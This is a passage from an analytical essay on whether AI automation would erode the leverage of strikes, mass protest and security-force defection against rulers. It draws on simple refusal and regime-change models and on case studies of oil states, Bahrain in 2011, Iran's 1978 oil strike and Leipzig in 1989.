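*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues pay little attention to conflict and assume that AI-enhanced security forces will prevent a revolution. It imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose living depends on AI, including employees of AI companies and infrastructure providers, who would defend the system against its opponents. The bloc is conjecture, but if it formed, resisters would face human opponents as well as machines, and the ruler would have human supporters who might one day withdraw their support.

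### How far automation has got

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could when most of these arguments appeared. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In April 2025 Drago and Laine cited METR's finding that this length was doubling every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

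Drago and Laine also predicted that companies would begin by hiring fewer junior staff, and there are some signs of this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread job losses. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay that raises the same concern about popular leverage, cautions that heavy investment in AI does not show that workers have become economically irrelevant.

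Experts disagree about whether AI will replace human workers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects AI to resemble earlier technological revolutions, in which machines took over some tasks and people moved to others. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), a summary of an interview, lists tacit knowledge, the know-how workers have never written down, as a barrier to automation. Drago and Laine also expect robots to lag behind AI that works on a screen. If they are right, governments will depend less on clerks well before they depend less on miners.

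### A simple model of refusal

Automation gives a ruler two advantages, which the argument combines. He needs fewer people, and he can more easily replace those who walk out. A simple model separates the two. It uses invented numbers for illustration and is not a published result.

Take one pillar, such as the tax office. Let *r* be the share of its people who refuse to work, *h* the share of its output that needs people, and *m* the share of the lost work that the ruler can replace, whether with AI, recruits or foreign staff. The loss is then

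*r* × *h* × (1 − *m*).

If the ruler can tolerate a loss of *t*, the share refusing must exceed

*t* / (*h*(1 − *m*)).

The table shows the result for a ruler who can tolerate losing a tenth of the output.

| Share of output that needs people (*h*) | Share of lost work replaced (*m*) | Refusal must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |
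| 20% | 60% | 125% |

In the fourth row, even a unanimous walkout only brings the ruler to the limit of what he can tolerate. In the last row, he would still have some margin. The forum essay's union is an extreme case, because the essay assumes that the employer can replace all the lost work at once. The Kolubara mines in 2000 were nearly the opposite case, because mining the coal required miners and the government had no obvious replacements.

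The percentages are shares of the pillar's own staff, which automation also shrinks. Suppose the tax office has 10,000 people, and the ruler can tolerate losing the work of at most 1,000 of them. AI then takes over 80 percent of the work and the office keeps 2,000 people, each doing as much as before. The share who must refuse to reach that limit rises from 10 to 50 percent, but the number stays at 1,000. If the ruler can also replace half the lost work, all 2,000 must refuse.

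Replacement raises the number of people who have to take part, while a smaller need for staff mainly changes who they are. The 8,000 people who lost their jobs can march, but they can no longer withhold work from the tax office. Organisers must persuade half of 2,000 people instead of a tenth of 10,000. Members of a smaller group may trust one another more easily, but a ruler can also vet them more carefully and afford to pay them better.

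The tolerable loss may also change. A government that had grown rich from AI might tolerate losing a fifth of its tax office's output rather than a tenth, which would double every figure in the last column. The model also gives everyone in the pillar equal weight. A real office may have a few people whose absence stops everything, so its average is a poor guide to what those few people could do.

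### When machines need people to be useful

The model's most important assumption is that total output is the sum of what people and machines produce. If people do 20 percent of the work and half of them leave, output falls by 10 percent and the machines produce as much as before. This is reasonable when people and machines do separate jobs or can take over from each other, but not when the machines cannot finish their work without people.

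Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. A high elasticity means that human and machine work are close substitutes. When the elasticity is low they are complements, and each is of little use without the other. The standard formula is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function:

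*Y* = (0.2 × *P*ᵏ + 0.8 × *A*ᵏ)¹ᐟᵏ

Here *Y* is output, *P* is people's work, *A* is AI's work, and *k* = 1 − 1/(elasticity of substitution). People's work has a weight of 0.2 and AI's work has a weight of 0.8. Both kinds of work start at 1, so output is also 1, and then people's work falls by half.

At an elasticity of 0.2, *k* is −4. Halving people's work turns *P*ᵏ into 0.5⁻⁴, which is 16. The bracket becomes 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 = 4, and raising 4 to the power of −1/4 gives 0.71. Output falls by 29 percent, even though people's weight in the formula is still only 0.2.

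| How human and machine work combine | Fall in output if half the human work stops | Refusal needed for a 10% fall | Fall if all human work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 13% | 41% | 100% |
| Elasticity of 0.2 | 29% | 28% | 100% |
| Fixed proportions | 50% | 10% | 100% |

These figures assume that the ruler cannot replace the missing people (*m* = 0). With perfect substitutes, the table gives 50 percent, the same as the simple model. With fixed proportions, a tenth of the staff is still enough, as it was when people did everything.

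In numbers of people, the conclusion can even reverse. Suppose each of the 2,000 remaining tax officials has to check and sign a fixed number of assessments that AI has drafted. If 200 of them refuse, a tenth of the assessments stop. Before automation it took 1,000 refusals to do that much damage. Automation has made each official responsible for five times as much output, and so has made each refusal five times as costly. (This holds only while the ruler needs the signature. If he can abolish it by decree, the officials become easy to replace.)

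The number of people who still have jobs is a poor measure of their leverage. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes an economy in which most people work as therapists, chefs or fitness instructors because customers want a human being. They might all be employed, but a strike by the world's podcasters, for example, would achieve nothing. The essay also notes that services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, yet strikes in the other 20 percent can still paralyse the country. A small number of truck drivers and dock workers can stop much of the service sector by refusing to work.

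The essay discusses "enduring complementarity" as a way its gloomy forecast could be wrong. AI might remain excellent at some kinds of work and poor at others, which people would still do. That would preserve people's leverage only if the state or the economy could not do without some of that work.

Complementarity may also be temporary. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as machines take over tasks and then collapse before automation is complete. Drago and Laine point to another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which the share of tasks that machines cannot do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages fall but later recover. In a competitive market, a wage roughly reflects what an employer loses when one worker leaves, so workers' leverage might follow a similar course. The remaining staff would have the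 most leverage partway through, when machines had multiplied what each person produced but the work still required people.

The length of a strike matters for similar reasons. In the first week, managers have to work with the procedures and equipment they already have, so the machines are likely to be much less useful without the strikers. Within a year, managers may redesign the work to need fewer people. A strike that nearly succeeds could even persuade a ruler to automate the jobs it affected.

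### Whether people will still take part

People who cannot act together can make little use of their leverage. Medieval peasants grew all the food, as *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* points out, but they were too poor, scattered and illiterate to coordinate and use that power. Economists study this problem with regime-change games, in which each person wants to take part only if enough others do, and the government falls when the number taking part passes a threshold.

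Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, define a government's strength as the share of citizens it can withstand resisting it. Citizens don't know this number, but each gets an estimate that is off by a random amount and right on average. A citizen who joins the resistance loses *c*, which is between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the government falls. An ordinary citizen therefore joins if they think the chance of success is higher than *c*. A committed share of the population, *a*, joins regardless.

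Leaving propaganda aside, the game has one solution. Ordinary citizens join if the government looks weaker than a certain cut-off, and the person exactly at the cut-off thinks the chance of success is *c*. Because errors in either direction are equally likely, it follows that when the government is just at its breaking point, a share 1 − *c* of ordinary citizens see it as weak enough to attack. Total participation is then

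*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

A government falls if its strength is below the breaking point. If a tenth of the citizens are committed and the cost is 0.5, the breaking point is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent.

The same game can describe the staff of a single pillar, with strength now meaning the share of refusals the ruler can withstand. In the tax office where people did 20 percent of the work and nobody could replace them, that share was 50 percent, which is below 55, so the ruler would lose. If he could then replace just under 30 percent of the lost work, the share would rise to 70 percent.

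If the typical error in people's impressions is 10 percentage points, the formula gives a fall in the share of staff refusing from 72 percent to 16 percent after a modest gain in the ruler's ability to replace people. If the staff had not noticed that he was stronger, 72 percent would still have refused, just enough to beat the new threshold of 70 percent. The ruler survives because most of his staff now expect the others to stay at work, and so stay at work themselves.

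Merely appearing strong could have the same effect. Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume that citizens take their impressions at face value, so propaganda works just as well as real strength. A ruler who can withstand 50 percent, but convinces his staff that he can withstand 70, will also face only 16 percent. This assumption probably exaggerates the power of propaganda, though Lukyanov and Makhmudova note that in an earlier model by the economist Chris Edmond, propaganda can deter even people who know that the government has reason to mislead them.

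An opposition can respond by showing how much the government still depends on its staff. In the model, these messages work as well as the government's own. The opposition can also recruit more committed members. Raising their share from 10 to 30 percent moves the breaking point from 55 to 65 percent, partly because others become more willing to join when they know some people will act regardless.

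Automation may also change what people risk by joining. If better surveillance makes punishment more likely and raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.8, the breaking point drops from 55 to 28 percent, and a ruler who could withstand only 30 percent would survive. Losing a job to AI could lower *c*, since someone without a job cannot be dismissed for protesting, but a person living on state payments might have more to lose than a worker with savings.

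In the game, only those who joined benefit from the government's fall. In reality, everyone would live under the new government, including those who took no risk, so people have an important reason to stay at home that the game leaves out. Actual participation could therefore be lower than these figures.

Automation can also leave a ruler vulnerable to non-cooperation. When a task needs people and machines in fixed proportions, the ruler in these examples can withstand refusal by only 10 percent of his staff. The model predicts that nearly all of the staff would join the refusal if they knew this. But they may not know, because someone who checks one part of an automated process may not realize how much would stop without that check, and the ruler has a strong reason not to tell them.

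## Oil states and foreign troops as a historical test

The closest evidence on how a mass campaign would fare against an automated state comes from rulers who already depended little on their own people. Some live on oil sales instead of taxes, and a few have hired police and soldiers from abroad. If non-cooperation is less effective when a ruler needs few of his own people, campaigns in these states should have done badly.

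Oil money and foreign recruits make a ruler less dependent on his people in different ways. Oil lets him keep paying his police while the shops are shut, and recruits from other countries have no relatives among the protesters. Because Bahrain had both in 2011, it is the closest case to what pessimists about AI expect, but it is also hard to tell which of the two mattered.

### Rentier state theory

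Economists use "rent" for income that comes from owning something scarce rather than from producing something. A rentier state gets much of its revenue as rent from abroad. In the past the source might have been gold or guano, but today it is nearly always oil. Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay, an early work on the idea, used Iran as its example.

Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, sets out the theory before criticising it. Foreign buyers pay the state directly, so it has little need to tax its people. Its main job becomes distributing money, and the recipients have less of a claim on the state than taxpayers would. Supporters of the theory reverse the American revolutionary slogan to "no representation without taxation". One of them, Giacomo Luciani, concluded that democracy "is not a problem for allocation states", which distribute money instead of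 collecting it.

Oil directly provides one of Sharp's six sources of power, material resources. The ruler can use the money to buy some of the others, such as skills and police, but authority is harder to buy.

Many oil states also rely on foreigners for ordinary work. In Saudi Arabia, Okruhlik writes, expatriates made up almost half the population, had almost no political power and depended on local sponsors. A strike by citizens may disrupt such an economy relatively little, and the government can deport foreigners who cause trouble. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Saudi government deported its Yemeni workforce as one of several measures against dissent.

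### Bahrain in 2011

Bahrain is a small island kingdom off the Saudi coast. The Sunni Muslim Al Khalifa family has ruled it since 1783, while most citizens are Shia. Demonstrations began on 14 February 2011, soon after Mubarak's fall in Egypt, and centred on the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama. The protesters wanted political reform, jobs, higher pay and an end to the policy of giving citizenship to foreign Sunnis.

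Matthiesen (2014), a Cambridge scholar of the region, thinks Bahrain probably had more protesters in proportion to its citizens than any other Arab country that month. Chenoweth's figure of over 6 percent, which made Bahrain an exception to the 3.5 percent rule, may understate the share of citizens who took part, because only about 570,000 of the roughly 1.23 million people living there in 2010 were citizens. Six percent of all residents is roughly 74,000 people. If nearly all of them were citizens, about one citizen in eight was at the largest event.

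The fullest account of the government's response comes from a commission that the king himself set up. It found that his forces had used torture, so its findings are hard to dismiss as a whitewash. Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues (2011), in *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry*, describe four separate armed bodies:

- the Public Security Forces, the interior ministry's police, who led both operations to clear the roundabout;
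- the Bahrain Defence Force, the regular military, which assisted in the first clearance and oversaw the second;
- the National Security Agency, an intelligence service that arrested leading opposition figures;
- the National Guard, three brigades of about 400 men each, which guarded buildings and ran checkpoints.

Members of Bahrain's ruling family ran the military, the interior ministry and the intelligence agency. The ranks included foreigners, particularly Pakistanis, and immigrants who had become citizens. On 9 March thousands of mostly Shia Bahrainis marched on the immigration office to protest against the naturalisation of Sunnis for military service. They also shouted slogans for unity between Sunnis and Shia, to make clear that they objected to the policy rather than to Sunnis.

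Others attacked the foreigners out of anger. Most of the attacks came on 13 and 14 March. Bassiouni and colleagues found that mobs killed four expatriates during the unrest. Pakistanis were the main targets because some of their countrymen served in the police and army. One group of men told their attackers they were labourers with no connection to the police, but the attackers beat them anyway.

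By then talks between the government and the opposition had broken down. *Countries at the Crossroads 2012* (2012) reports that King Hamad had planned six weeks of dialogue but abandoned it after two days. On 14 March, at his request, troops from neighbouring monarchies began to arrive under the flag of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the regional alliance. The Saudi National Guard came first, followed by units from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and Kuwait sent ships. The force numbered about 5,000, roughly four times the size of Bahrain's National Guard.

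The Gulf troops seem to have done little or none of the repression themselves. The Bahraini government said that they had orders to prepare for a foreign attack and help guard important sites, and that they never fired on or confronted civilians. The commission examined one claim that a Saudi unit had shot a woman and traced the shooting to a Bahraini army unit. But the Gulf troops moved into bases that Bahraini soldiers had left for field duty, so they may have freed local troops for the crackdown. *Countries at the Crossroads 2012* argues that the foreign troops' arrival ruled out anything except a military solution.

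The king declared a state of emergency on 15 March. His forces cleared the roundabout for good the next day and later demolished the monument at its centre. PBS's *Independent Commission Bahrain Tortured Activists in Deadly Crackdown* counts 35 deaths in the unrest and its aftermath. Human Rights Watch reports that the independent commission also documented the unfair dismissal of thousands of professionals, workers and students. The government later took steps to reinstate some of them, but the number of dismissals suggests that it could do without their work for a while.

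Some policemen or soldiers may have refused orders, but there was no large-scale defection of the kind Stephan and Chenoweth counted. The king kept his throne. Protests continued sporadically after the emergency ended in June.

### Why the security forces stayed loyal

Oil money is the simplest explanation, because it let the king pay his forces and keep his government running during the protests, regardless of tax revenue. But Bahrain's rulers had defeated mass movements without money on that scale, before the oil boom of the 1970s made the Gulf monarchies rich. Matthiesen describes how the authorities arrested and exiled the leaders of a reform movement in 1956 and suppressed a workers' uprising in 1965 that had paralysed key parts of the economy.

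Foreign recruitment fits the theory of defection better. A Pakistani policeman in Manama was unlikely to have family or friends among the protesters, unlike a Serbian conscript. His job, and perhaps his right to live in the country, depended on the government. The attacks on Pakistanis gave him another reason to stay loyal, as trainers in civil resistance would have predicted. How much this explains depends on what share of the units that cleared the streets was foreign. Bahraini citizens also served in those forces, and most of them evidently obeyed.

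Religious division could explain the force's obedience even if it had included no foreigners. The force was mostly Sunni, the crowd was mostly Shia, and many Sunnis had come to fear the protesters. On 3 March, Shia students fought with teenagers from naturalised Sunni families in Hamad Town, and Bassiouni and colleagues write that the protests became more sectarian afterwards. Sharp expected conversion to get harder as social distance grew, and here the distance was between two groups of citizens. But the 1956 movement also failed, even though it had brought Sunnis and Shia together.

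The Gulf troops arrived too late to explain the security forces' loyalty over the whole month, because Bahraini police and soldiers had already cleared the roundabout for the first time in February. The intervention better explains the government's confidence in mid-March, when it gave up on talks and ended the protests within days. Officers may also have assumed from the start that Saudi Arabia would not let the monarchy fall, in which case the prospect of intervention influenced them before the troops arrived. Britain had similarly backed the ruling family in 1956 and 1965, and after the 1965 uprising it installed a British colonial policeman, Ian Henderson, as head of security.

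A single case cannot separate these explanations, because they depend on one another. Oil income helped pay for recruits from abroad, the religious divide gave the king a reason to want them, and the Saudi monarchy had its own reasons to fear a Shia uprising next door. Bahrain does show that, even without automation, a very large crowd can fail when the men facing it have few ties to it.

The method is hard to copy in a large country, however. The Gulf states sent about one soldier for every 114 Bahraini citizens. At that ratio, Iran, with 36 million people in 1978, would have needed more than 300,000 foreign troops, and no neighbour was likely to provide them. If machines could one day police a population reliably, the ruler of a large state might be able to buy them instead of bringing in foreign troops, and large states could become more like Bahrain. This is conjecture, and it assumes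 that the machines would need few people to run them.

### What the statistical studies found

Larger samples can show whether Bahrain was unusual. Kirisci and Demirhan (2019), in *Resource Wealth as Leverage*, found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to fail in states with more natural resource wealth, especially oil wealth. They argue that a government can use this money to neutralise the campaign's potential supporters at home and abroad. Those supporters could include an officer with a generous salary or a foreign government that wants to keep buying oil.

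Oil may also stop campaigns from starting. The evidence comes from a later version of Chenoweth's campaign data, matched with oil and gas revenue per person in every autocracy from 1945 to 2013. Only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and a maximalist aim counted. New nonviolent campaigns began in 142 of the 7,438 country-years (one country in one year), or about 2 percent.

Mean and median oil revenue suggest opposite relationships between oil and new campaigns. Mean revenue was about $970 per person in years without a new campaign and $174 in years with one, which suggests that oil discourages campaigns. But median revenue was 38 cents in years without a new campaign and $14 in years with one. A few very rich Gulf states, where campaigns rarely start, raise the first mean.

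A regression can allow for this by letting the effect of oil change direction as revenue rises. The model uses *x*, the natural logarithm of revenue per person plus one, and holds constant the country's population, income, human rights record and several other factors. With the estimated coefficients, oil multiplies the odds of a new campaign by

exp(0.260*x* − 0.061*x*²).

The table gives the result at four levels of revenue. Because new campaigns are rare, the change in the odds is close to the change in the probability.

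| Oil and gas revenue per person per year | Odds of a new campaign, compared with no oil |
|---|---|
| $7 | 1.3 times as high |
| $70 | About the same |
| $1,000 | One third |
| $10,000 | About one sixteenth |

The small rise at the top of the table is uncertain because it is statistically significant in only some versions of the model. The fall at high revenue is more robust, but it is a pattern across countries, and we can't tell from it why organisers held back. They may have expected to lose, or people in very rich states may have had less to protest about.

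Colgan (2015) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Oil, domestic conflict, and opportunities for democratization*. He studied non-democracies from 1946 to 2004 and found that oil hindered democratisation only where there was violent domestic conflict. Ten of the eleven transitions to democracy in oil states since 1945 took place without such conflict. He argues that oil states have more civil wars than others, yet longer-lasting autocracies, because both sides can use oil to pay for fighting but the government usually controls more of it, so rebels seldom win.

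Peace Science Digest's *Oil-Rich Dictatorships Will Not Be Overthrown by Armed Rebellions*, a summary for campaigners of Colgan's study, goes further and claims that opposition groups in oil states "have the upper hand" when they use nonviolent methods. Colgan's count cannot support this. A transition without civil war may not involve a mass campaign, because a ruler or his generals may negotiate it among themselves. The count also leaves out failed campaigns. In an invented example, oil states see 100 peaceful campaigns, ten of which bring democracy, and five armed campaigns, one of which does. Ten of the eleven transitions are peaceful, but the armed campaigns have twice the success rate.

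Most of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because they make different comparisons. Kirisci and Demirhan compare nonviolent campaigns in oil states with those elsewhere, while the digest compares nonviolent with armed opposition inside oil states. Both could be right if oil makes every kind of revolt harder and armed revolt hardest.

If oil makes nonviolent campaigns fail more often, it should also make peaceful transitions rarer, but Colgan found no such effect. Perhaps most peaceful transitions in oil states did not depend on campaigns, or perhaps eleven transitions are too few to show a moderate effect. The campaigns that start in oil states may also be unrepresentative. If organisers there act only when their prospects are unusually good, the failure rate will understate how much oil hurts campaigns.

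The studies share a more basic limit as evidence about automation. They measure how much money a state gets from its resources, while Sharp's theory concerns how much the state would lose if people refused to cooperate, and the two were very different in Iran.

### The Iranian oil strike of 1978–79

The Shah's government got most of its revenue from oil exports, so according to rentier theory it should have been well protected against its own people. The oil money did protect it if people refused to pay taxes, but it still needed the workers who produced the oil.

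Refinery workers began walking out in September 1978, and by the end of October the strike had spread across the southern oilfields. Histories of the revolution commonly put the number of strikers at about 37,000. Output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to around 1.5 million within weeks. In early November the Shah appointed a military government, which arrested strikers and threatened others with dismissal, and production partly recovered. The workers struck again in December. By the end of the month exports had stopped, and Iran was short of fuel for its own use.

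Iran had about 36 million people, so the oil strikers were roughly one in a thousand, far below the 3.5 percent threshold. On these figures, each striker took about 120 barrels a day off the market. At around $13 a barrel, the country lost nearly $60 million a day.

The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, and his last government fell on 11 February, when military commanders declared the army neutral. The oil workers' strike was one of several causes. Millions of people had marched in December, bank and government staff had also gone on strike, and conscripts were deserting. But the oil strike deprived the government of the income that was supposed to make it independent of its people, just when it most needed money to pay soldiers and buy off opponents.

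The Shah's government could arrest striking oil workers but could not quickly replace their skills. The same was true of the miners at Kolubara. In the previous section's model of refusal, the share of lost work that the Shah could replace was low in the industry that funded the rest of his government. Because oil revenue let him govern without relying on most Iranians, he depended more on the few who produced the oil.

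Bahrain's king was less exposed to such a strike. Most of his country's crude oil came from Abu Safah, an offshore field shared with Saudi Arabia and operated by the Saudi state oil company, so Bahraini workers could not have shut it down. Knowing who can stop the income, and whether they have any reason to side with the protesters, is therefore more useful than knowing that a country is an oil state. The same questions would apply to the engineers and suppliers who keep an automated economy running.

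### How oil money creates opponents

Okruhlik objects that rentier theory leaves out politics. "Money does not spend itself", she writes. Somebody decides who gets it, and people notice when others are left out. Her evidence comes from Saudi Arabia, where she conducted 118 interviews in 1989 and 1990 and spoke to dozens of other people later.

In her account, the royal family's spending created opponents by leaving some groups resentful and giving others the means to organise. The Shia of the Eastern Province worked in the oil industry but had few schools and hospitals. Money to develop their region came only after they rioted in 1979–80. Merchants in the western Hejaz region lost business when the government moved embassies and bank headquarters to Riyadh, and their sense of a separate identity grew stronger.

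The religious universities are her best example of spending that helped people organise. When oil income fell in the mid-1980s, the government cut most programmes but kept funding Islamic education to strengthen its religious credentials. By the early 1990s a quarter of all university students were in religious institutions, which had libraries, computers and fax machines. These institutions became the centre of early opposition to the royal family. In May 1991, 453 religious scholars, judges and professors, groups the government had counted among its supporters, signed a petition for reforms, including a fairer distribution of wealth.

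The king responded by cancelling two years of mortgage payments, at a cost of more than $1 billion, and cutting the fee for registering a car from $280 to $80. He also created an advisory council whose members he appointed and could dismiss. A government that gives people money still has to worry about what they think of their share. Okruhlik observes that a threat to cut subsidies in an oil state provokes the same kind of opposition that a new tax would provoke elsewhere.

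This is good evidence against the idea that oil makes a population quiet, but weaker evidence that the population can win. The Saudi royal family arrested preachers, replaced senior clerics who would not condemn a later petition, and stayed in power. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could well face plenty of dissent, some of it from people whose education it might have paid for, while its people had little leverage over it.

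### Where the comparison breaks down

Oil states still employ people in every institution that keeps them in power. Bahrain's foreign policemen needed wages, could go home, and could in principle have refused to hurt anyone. An automated force would differ from them more than they differed from Serbian conscripts. Bahrain is therefore evidence of what happens when police have weak ties to protesters, but not of what happens when there are hardly any police to persuade. Similarly, no oil state has governed without clerks and engineers, and the Iranian strike succeeded because one group of skilled workers was still indispensable. The historical record may therefore overstate what resisters could achieve against a state that has automated this work.

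Welfare biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Many oil governments provide subsidised housing, free health care and public jobs, and some of the people who stay at home during a protest are content with this arrangement. The low rate of new campaigns in the richest oil states therefore partly reflects a lack of desire to protest, as well as an inability to win. An automated state might share its income in the same way, or it might decide that it no longer needed to. If it kept the money, it would have an oil state's revenue without the goodwill that oil states have bought, and none of the cases or studies here includes such a government.

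## Soldiers and police who refuse orders

Soldiers and police who refused orders helped bring down Milosevic, while Bahrain's king survived because enough of his forces obeyed him. Stephan and Chenoweth found large-scale defections in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so a ruler who could prevent defections would remove one of the main ways campaigns win. Whether machines could prevent them depends on why people refuse orders and which parts of repression still need people.

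### Why people refuse

Trainers in civil resistance put most weight on soldiers' ties to the crowd, like those Serbia's conscripts had in 2000. Professional norms can also lead officers to refuse orders if they joined to fight foreign armies and consider shooting civilians a crime.

Other reasons are more calculating. An officer who refuses may go to prison if the ruler survives, but if he obeys and the ruler falls, he may have to answer for the deaths under the next government. Let *p* be the chance, in his view, that the ruler survives. *R* is the punishment for refusing, *L* is the later punishment for having fired, and *m* is what it costs him personally to harm the people in front of him. He does better by refusing if

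*m* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *pR*,

which is the same as saying that *p* is below (*m* + *L*)/(*R* + *L*). The table uses invented numbers.

| Who receives the order | *m* | *L* | *R* | Refuses if the ruler's chance of survival is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript who knows people in the crowd | 4 | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| Professional with few ties to it | 1 | 5 | 10 | 40% |
| Remote operator whom nobody can identify | 1 | 1 | 10 | 18% |
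| Remote operator whose actions leave a full record | 1 | 20 | 10 | 70% |

The conscript refuses while the ruler still looks more likely than not to survive, whereas the anonymous operator obeys until the ruler looks almost certain to fall. But remote operators need not be anonymous. A drone's control system can record who flew it and what its camera saw, and a court could use the recording. In the last row, such records make the operator more willing to refuse than the conscript. A ruler could tell his operators to keep no records, but he would then find it harder to tell which of them were not fully carrying out their orders.

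The chance of survival also depends on what other units do. When one regiment refuses, officers in the next have reason to lower their estimate of *p*, and some of them will then refuse too. Defections therefore tend to come in quick succession, and rulers try to stop units from learning about one another's doubts.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

In autumn 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig marched on Monday evenings after prayers for peace in the churches. On 7 October, the fortieth anniversary of the East German state, police and the Stasi, the secret police, used force against demonstrators in Berlin and other cities and arrested about 1,200. The next day the party leader, Erich Honecker, told his regional secretaries to prevent further disturbances. The head of the Stasi ordered his staff to carry their service weapons at all times.

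The historian Hertle describes the plan for Monday 9 October in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. The Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 police, Stasi men, factory militiamen and soldiers, though most of the army stayed in the background. Another 5,000 party members and state employees were to argue with the demonstrators. The forces were to stop a march from forming. If that failed, they would split up the march, surround the groups and arrest the ringleaders. They had rehearsed the dispersal the day before.

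Police commanders had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 came, most of them within about a quarter of an hour. Officials at the interior ministry in Berlin watched on a live television link without sound. The march set off between 6.15 and 6.30 p.m. At 6.35 Straßenburg got the interior minister to agree that his men should protect themselves instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, who was in charge of the party's operations in the city, then ordered them to act only if the crowd attacked people or buildings.

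Accounts differ over who made the decision. According to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, Straßenburg suggested the retreat, nobody could reach Honecker by phone, and the acting party secretary revoked the order on his own authority. Hertle writes that the minister approved the police chief's request. In both accounts, the initiative came from Leipzig. Hackenberg also phoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, to ask whether the police should still break up the march at the main station. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station.

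Some of the men had made their choice earlier. Only one battalion of the factory militia turned up at full strength, and five companies had between 40.2 and 58.3 percent of their men. Hertle writes that half had stayed at home or changed sides. The party had created this militia after an uprising in 1953, as a reserve for civil conflict. It had about 200,000 members nationwide, mostly party members who served part-time with coworkers. According to the archive text accompanying Stasi Mediathek's *Einschätzung der Einsatzbereitschaft der Kampfgruppen bei der Aktion "Jubiläum 40"*, a secret-police report from later that month, many resigned or refused because they would not act "against colleagues". Early in 1989, militia members had protested against training for street fighting, and the authorities had dropped the plan.

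In the best-known refusal of 1989, militiamen stayed away and commanders decided not to use the several thousand men they still had, but there was no mutiny on the street. Hertle thinks the size of the crowd broke the forces' will to act. The marchers outnumbered them by about nine to one, and the interior ministry's chief of staff saw no way to push so many people off the ring road. The marchers also gave the forces no pretext for violence. Civil rights activists had distributed 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence, and DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* notes that the security forces had expected the protest to turn violent. The crowd was all in one place, though it was only about 0.4 percent of East Germany's population, far below 3.5 percent.

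Machines would have changed some of what happened in Leipzig. They would have turned up, so the missing militiamen would have mattered less. If they could also have moved 70,000 people without a massacre, Straßenburg might not have asked to retreat. The standing order was to disperse the march, and men in Leipzig cancelled it when slow communication with Berlin left them without clear instructions. An automated force might have carried it out unless someone with the right authority cancelled it in time, and a ruler could have chosen not to give that authority to anyone in Leipzig.

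### Who is more likely to defect

Activists often expect conscripts to refuse orders, and that expectation may matter as much as what conscripts do. During Algeria's mass protests of 2019, Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, reminded some respondents in an online survey that most of the country's soldiers were conscripts. These respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. They distinguished officers, who might want to defend the regime, from ordinary soldiers, who might not. Cebul and Grewal also compared countries from 1945 to 2013 and found that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year. Conscription was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more success.

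Daily records are less encouraging. In *Divided loyalty*, Margulies and Johnson (2025) examined more than 36,000 protest-day events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. They found no evidence that conscription made soldiers less violent towards protesters, and governments with conscript armies were more likely to send soldiers against protests. They found only weak evidence of less violence where a larger share of the population served in the military.

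The two studies may both be right, because most protest days draw far smaller crowds than Leipzig did. A conscript may obey orders against a few hundred people but refuse when facing half the city. Conscription may also work mainly by encouraging people to protest, and the size of the crowd may then make soldiers hesitate. In that case, a ruler who publicly replaced conscripts with machines could reduce turnout before anyone found out how well the machines worked.

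Recruits' backgrounds can matter more than whether they volunteered. Armies recruited heavily from the ruler's own ethnic or religious group are more likely to defend him against an uprising by another group. In Syria after 2011, many Sunni conscripts deserted, while units whose officers came mainly from the president's Alawite minority kept fighting. Bahrain used foreign recruits for a similar reason.

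"Defection" also covers very different acts. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Shirking is easy to hide in a human force, where a patrol can arrive late or fail to find anybody. It would be harder to hide if a command centre tracked every vehicle and recorded every instruction. Automation could therefore reduce the shirking that nonviolent campaigns encourage, even while the police are still human.

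How a ruler organises his forces also affects defection. Many rulers create rival forces with overlapping duties so that one can stop another from staging a coup. Dahl (2016) found in *Military Defection* that defection was more likely where rulers had used a broad set of such protections, which may help to explain why some apparently solid regimes collapse quickly. In work before his critique of the campaign data, Dworschak found that splitting forces to guard against a coup raises the risk of defection, because it creates grievances and makes supervision harder, while splitting them into specialised units lowers it. According to Peace Science Digest, he estimated that the likelihood of defection in an average country falls from 76 to 14 percent when specialisation goes from minimal to moderate.

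Some of that large drop may reflect other differences between governments that can build specialised forces and those that can't. If the effect holds even roughly, a separate drone unit for crowd control might lower the risk of defection simply by being specialised, even if it needed as many people as the riot police it replaced.

### The chain of repression

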